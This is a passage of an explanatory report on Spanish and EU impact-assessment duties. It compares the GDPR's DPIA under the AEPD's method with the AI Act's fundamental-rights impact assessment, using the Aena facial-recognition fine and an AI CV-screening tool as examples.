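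The controller submits the consultation and the full DPIA through the AEPD's electronic office. The authority has eight weeks to reply and can extend this to fourteen if the processing is complex. It can also pause the deadline while it waits for further information. An employer that hopes to use the tool in September should therefore consult well before August.

When a controller consults it, the AEPD may comment on the risk analysis, the safeguards and the assessment of necessity, but it doesn't approve the DPIA, provide legal certainty or design a solution. The controller can't come back to have its corrections checked. The AEPD can also use its other powers, including investigations and bans. A controller with a weak DPIA may therefore be reluctant to consult it, although the controller would be in a worse position if the AEPD discovered the processing later.

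### When to review the assessment

The AEPD prefers to tie reviews to events rather than fixed dates. These events include technological updates, new purposes, ineffective safeguards, changes in the number of people exercising their rights, and incidents in similar processing elsewhere. For example, the employer should review its DPIA if the supplier replaces the model or if another company's CV tool proves discriminatory.

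Replacing people with technology also triggers an update to the DPIA. This can happen without anyone deciding it, if busy recruiters gradually stop reading the CVs at the bottom of the ranking. The employer would notice only if it tracked how often recruiters disagreed with the tool. A controller that plans a change must update the DPIA before making it. If the change comes from outside, the controller must update the DPIA immediately, before continuing with the processing.

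### Aena's facial recognition

The largest fine the AEPD has imposed concerned a DPIA. BOE (2026) records a penalty of €10,043,002 against the airport operator Aena for infringing Article 35, and GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* dates the decision to 6 November 2025. According to CMS, the previous record was a €10 million fine against Google. The GDPR usually caps fines for this kind of infringement at €10 million, but for companies the cap is 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

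Aena used facial recognition to control passengers' access at security checkpoints, boarding and self-service bag drops, according to the AEPD's *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*. CMS reports that the main defect in Aena's DPIA was that it didn't show the processing was necessary and proportionate. The AEPD temporarily suspended the processing.

Aena's design made necessity harder to show. According to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined 11M over biometric boarding program*, Aena stored biometric templates centrally and compared each passenger with many others, which the AEPD said increased the danger of leaks and reduced passengers' control over their data. The decision cites the view of "the Committee", evidently the EDPB, that airports could speed up passenger flow less intrusively. In its opinion on airport facial recognition, which the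 AEPD published in Spanish, the EDPB said that controllers must consider less intrusive means even if the technology is especially effective.

The AEPD also found that the system collected and kept far more information than manual checks did, according to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025). Biometric Update adds that Aena failed to tell passengers clearly how long it would keep their data. The Spanish Eye reports that Aena had consulted the AEPD twice during the pilot phase but had not corrected the shortcomings.

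Aena disputes the decision. In a statement on 25 November 2025, it said that it had completed its impact assessments before the programmes began, that passengers had given informed consent and that no data had leaked (Aena, 2025). It called the duty formal and the fine disproportionate, and said it would go to court. The courts do not appear to have ruled yet.

The claim that Aena carried out assessments matters because some accounts suggest otherwise. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, for example, states that Aena failed to carry one out. Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million* (2025) reports more precisely that there was no valid assessment. Aena may have a reasonable argument about the size of the fine, since passengers volunteered and there was no leak. But whether the system was necessary at all is a substantive question. Aena wants to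 restart the programme, and the AEPD's December 2026 guide may help it slightly, because the existence of ordinary document checks would not by itself make facial recognition unnecessary.

Outsiders can't easily judge the assessments. The AEPD refused a request for the case file on grounds of public security, commercial interests and confidentiality, and referred the applicant to its published decision. Controllers have no duty to publish a DPIA, although the AEPD recommends publishing parts that would build trust.

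### Common failures

In its defence, Aena made the common mistake of answering the question of necessity with evidence about something else. Consent may provide a legal basis, and good security may prevent leaks, but neither shows that a less intrusive system wouldn't work. The AEPD says that controllers confuse the necessity test with finding a legal basis, deciding whether they need a DPIA, and limiting the data to what the purpose requires. The employer with the CV tool could make the last of these mistakes by removing names and photographs from CVs and concluding that this shows the scoring is necessary.

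Another failure is to describe the benefits in detail and the harm in a few lines. The AEPD treats this imbalance as a sign that a DPIA is incomplete. The imbalance can easily arise because the controller can take the benefits from the supplier's brochure but has to investigate the harm itself.

The AEPD also warns against "adjusting" the evaluation until the result suits the organisation. A controller that does this hasn't dealt with the risks properly and is liable for the consequences. With the CV tool, the employer might only need to change the effect of its bias tests from "significant" to "maximum" to get the result it wants. The AEPD allows controllers to judge effectiveness from their own or others' experience, so the rating may be hard to disprove, but the AEPD can ask for the reasons behind it. The employer should therefore keep the test results and record why it chose each rating,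 preferably before calculating the total.

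## Adding the AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment

Some organisations will have to do a second assessment alongside the DPIA. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems whether or not they use personal data, and sets detailed rules for those it classes as high-risk. A high-risk AI system is either part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The CV tool is in the second group because Annex III includes software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates.

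A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so the CV tool remains high-risk. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) wants regulators to apply the exception narrowly so that it doesn't become a loophole.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The CV tool's supplier is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA) is the deployer's task, but only some deployers have to do one.

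### Which deployers need a FRIA

Under the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty covers:

- public bodies that use a system for any purpose in Annex III except critical infrastructure;
- private entities that provide public services, with the same exception;
- any deployer that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

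Most private employers fall into none of these groups. The scope of the second group is unclear because the article doesn't require the entity to use the system for the public service itself. Read literally, it would oblige a private hospital that provides public health care to carry out a FRIA before using an AI system to rank nurses' CVs.

The comparison below takes account of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

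| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | Use of a high-risk AI system by a deployer that Article 27 covers |
| Responsible party | Controller | Deployer |
| Rights covered | People's rights and freedoms, as the processing affects them | Fundamental rights, as the AI system affects them |
| Timing | Before processing starts; duty in force since 2018 | Before first use; duty applies from 2 December 2027 |
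| Recipient | The AEPD, only if the risk remains high | The market surveillance authority, in nearly every case |
| Maximum fine | €10 million, or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover if higher | Left to national law |

A DPIA and a FRIA differ less in the rights they cover than their names suggest. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, read the GDPR's "rights and freedoms" as including all fundamental rights established in the EU. Discrimination by the CV tool therefore belongs in both assessments. But a FRIA also covers people whose data the system never handles, such as the children of someone whose benefits claim it helps to reject.

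The AI Act sets no maximum fine for a missing FRIA. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed duties, which include deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA duty under Article 27. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, but Spain has not yet passed the law that would set them.

### What a FRIA contains and what a DPIA already supplies

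Article 27 lists six elements. A DPIA made by the AEPD's method supplies part of each.

| Required in the FRIA | Already in the DPIA | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | Purpose, phases and life cycle of the data | A check against the purpose stated by the provider |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Scale of processing and retention periods | Period and frequency of use |
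| People and groups likely to be affected | People whose data it processes | Anyone else affected |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Risk factors, probability and impact | Harm unrelated to personal data, and differences between groups |
| Human oversight | Safeguards such as a recruiter's review | The oversight measures in the provider's instructions |
| Measures if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Mostly preventive safeguards | Remedies, people in charge and a complaints procedure |

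A FRIA needs to state who might be harmed and how, for example "the tool may rank applicants lower if they took time off to care for children". The AEPD's risk score is of little use for this, since a residual score of 0.68 includes neither detail. The controller's notes on each risk factor will be more helpful.

None of the six elements requires the deployer to show that it needs the system. A deployer could fully describe the harm, the oversight and the complaints procedure in a FRIA without considering whether a short application form would work just as well. Only the DPIA includes the necessity test, which Aena's assessment failed, so a FRIA can't replace a DPIA.

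The original Article 27(4) provided that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the obligations. Since July 2026, the deployer "may" instead refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, but it still has to cover all six elements. Copying the sections is probably safer than referring to them, because the market surveillance authority receives the FRIA and may never have seen the DPIA.

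### Information from the provider

If a deployer of a high-risk AI system must carry out a DPIA, Article 26(9) requires it to use the information the provider supplies under Article 13. That information includes instructions covering the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Article 26(9) applies to the private employer even though the employer needs no FRIA.

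It closes the gap that the GDPR leaves for suppliers that never handle the CVs. But the instructions describe the system in general. If the supplier measured the CV tool's accuracy on applications for office jobs in Germany, the employer would still have to find out how well the tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Spain.

Testing for bias may require data that employers don't normally hold, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The July 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which exceptionally allows deployers to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough for the task. The employer can't pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so if the supplier normally runs the tests, the employer would have to find a way to run them itself. It also has to delete the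 data once it has corrected the bias. Using sensitive data would also bring the tests under criterion 4 of the 2019 list.

### When the duty begins

Articles 26 and 27 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the uses affected by the delay. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the institutions separated these amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus so that they would take effect before the original deadline.

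Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a system was on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only after a significant change in its design. According to a recital to the amending regulation, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. If one bank bought a scoring system in 2026, another could therefore start using the same model in 2029, apparently without carrying out a FRIA. The GDPR has no such exception, so the second bank would need a DPIA from the start.

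Providers and deployers of systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It isn't obvious whether this covers a CV tool sold to every kind of employer, so a council that already uses one would be unwise to assume that the deadline doesn't apply.

The European Commission's AI Office must also produce a FRIA template, with room for material from the DPIA. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that sets out a participatory method, notes that no template existed when it was written. The AI Office does not appear to have published one since. Deployers must submit the completed template when they notify the authority of their results, so they can't fully prepare their notifications without it.

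Public bodies that want to start earlier can use the five-phase process in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or an existing assessment by the provider. The deployer must update the information if any of the six elements changes.

### Four cases

These cases assume that each system first reaches the market after 2 December 2027.

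A private manufacturer that uses an AI CV tool to choose whom to interview needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which must draw on the provider's instructions. It normally doesn't need the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

A city council that uses the same tool to hire administrative staff needs both assessments, although the software and the applicants' data may be identical. The council also has to consider the constitutional right to access public posts on equal terms, which doesn't bind the manufacturer in the same way. It should carry out the FRIA before the first selection process and notify the authority of the results.

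A bank that uses AI to decide which customers can have a loan needs both a DPIA and a FRIA. It needs the DPIA because the system rates people, contributes to decisions about a contract and uses data on their finances, which meets criteria 1, 2 and 4 of the 2019 list. It needs the FRIA because credit scoring is one of the two uses for which Article 27 covers every deployer. A system that only detects fraud would not need a FRIA on this ground, because Annex III excludes it from the entry on creditworthiness, but it might still need a DPIA.

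A supermarket chain analyses loyalty-card purchases to predict what each customer will buy next and which offers will work. Annex III has no entry for ordinary retail marketing, so the chain doesn't need a FRIA. But it does need a DPIA, because it profiles people on a large scale and purchases of baby products or gluten-free food can reveal sensitive information.

### How often the two laws overlap

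Pandit and Rintamäki also report an earlier study by Rintamäki and colleagues, which found 94 distinct conditions under which an organisation may need a DPIA. The conditions came from the GDPR, the EDPB's guidelines and the lists of 30 data protection authorities in the European Economic Area. The researchers compared them with the 25 high-risk uses they counted in Annex III. A DPIA was necessary for 22 of the uses and could be necessary for the other three, depending on the circumstances.

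This supports the advice to start with the DPIA, but the figures count entries in a law, not systems in use. They therefore don't mean that 88% of high-risk AI systems need a DPIA, let alone that most DPIAs need a FRIA too. The supermarket's system and many others like it are not among the 25 uses. Pandit and Rintamäki also treat all AI as a new technology, which is broader than the AEPD's criterion 10.

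### The Catalan method

In January 2025, the Catalan Data Protection Authority published a FRIA method separate from its DPIA method. It developed the method with Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin. Mantelero had already examined the legal duty and proposed the main elements of a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

The method has three phases: describing the system and identifying the rights at stake, analysing the risks, and managing them. For each right, the assessor estimates likelihood from the probability of harm and the number of people exposed, and estimates severity from the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it. The assessor then chooses safeguards and estimates both again.

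The Catalan method differs from the AEPD's formula mainly in keeping the rights separate. For the council's CV tool, the assessor might report a high risk of discrimination and a medium risk to privacy, where the AEPD's formula would give a single total. The Catalan results are therefore easier to act on, although they depend just as much on the assessor's judgement. A council could use the AEPD's method for its DPIA and the Catalan one for the rights analysis in its FRIA.

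### Participation and transparency

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, calls the article's assessment duty a step forward but criticises its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. CECU wants the people affected to take an active part in the assessments, and it wants transparency mechanisms so that others can oversee them.

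The criticism of the procedure is fair, because Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to consult anyone or publish the FRIA. *Proposing PaFRIA* points out that Recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders, but recitals aren't binding. The July 2026 amendments changed only the paragraphs on the DPIA and the template, so they didn't address CECU's concerns.

One transparency rule in the Act partly meets the second demand. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database, with summaries of the FRIA's findings and of any DPIA. Job applicants could look up at least an outline of the council's CV tool there. The rule doesn't apply to a private bank, so its customers would have no similar way to learn what its FRIA found.

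Wider consultation would take time and money, which matters more to a small council than to a bank. But a council that consults applicants and trade unions for its DPIA could ask them about the FRIA at the same time.

### Who supervises in Spain

The AEPD supervises DPIAs, but the FRIA goes to a market surveillance authority, and Spain planned to have several. A government draft law would make AESIA, the AI supervision agency, responsible for supervising many systems and Spain's single point of contact. The AEPD and the regional data protection authorities would supervise certain prohibited practices and high-risk AI systems, including some connected with policing.

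In report 0005/2026, the AEPD (2026) objected to several parts of the plan. It questioned whether it should supervise systems used to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, because the governing council of the judiciary and the public prosecutor's office already oversee data processing for judicial purposes. It also objected that the government had budgeted nothing for the new work. The AEPD estimated that it needed €3 million for an AI department with 31 posts and 7 support posts. After a later draft gave it more tasks, it estimated a further €450,000 for seven senior posts. The funding objection is hard to answer because the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources.

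The other main objection concerned independence. The draft allowed AESIA to coordinate the other authorities, take measures after serious incidents and run the only anonymous reporting channel. The AEPD wanted independent authorities to have their own channels and not be bound by AESIA's coordination measures. It welcomed a clause that already made the joint coordination body's decisions non-binding on them.

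The AEPD also argued that technical assistance from AESIA would make it dependent on another body. This argument is less convincing, because the draft allowed such assistance only under agreements between the two agencies, which the AEPD could refuse to sign. Without a budget, however, the AEPD might have little choice but to sign them.

Two of the AEPD's smaller comments matter more to the people affected. It asked for a single place to complain, since people can't easily work out which authority is responsible. It also noted that the draft didn't make it a serious infringement for deployers to use a system for a purpose the provider hadn't intended. An example would be a council that bought the CV tool for recruitment and then used it to choose staff for redundancy.

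The government's bill has not become law. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported in June that the parliamentary gazette had published it. In October, the prime minister called a general election for 29 November, as *Qué pasa con las leyes pendientes tras convocarse elecciones* (López-Carrasco, 2026) reports. *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026) lists AI regulation among the measures that lapsed as a result. The next government will have to introduce a new bill and pass it by December 2027 if it wants the penalties and the division of tasks in place when the first FRIAs are due.

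This also casts doubt on the claim in El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) that AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. That figure is the AI Act's upper limit for prohibited practices, and the bill that would have set Spain's own penalties lapsed.

The AEPD's powers over DPIAs don't depend on the new law. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. They keep any power they already have to ask the deployer directly. Once FRIAs are due, the AEPD could therefore compare a council's FRIA and DPIA. If the council described the risk of discrimination as serious in one and negligible in the other, it would have to explain why.
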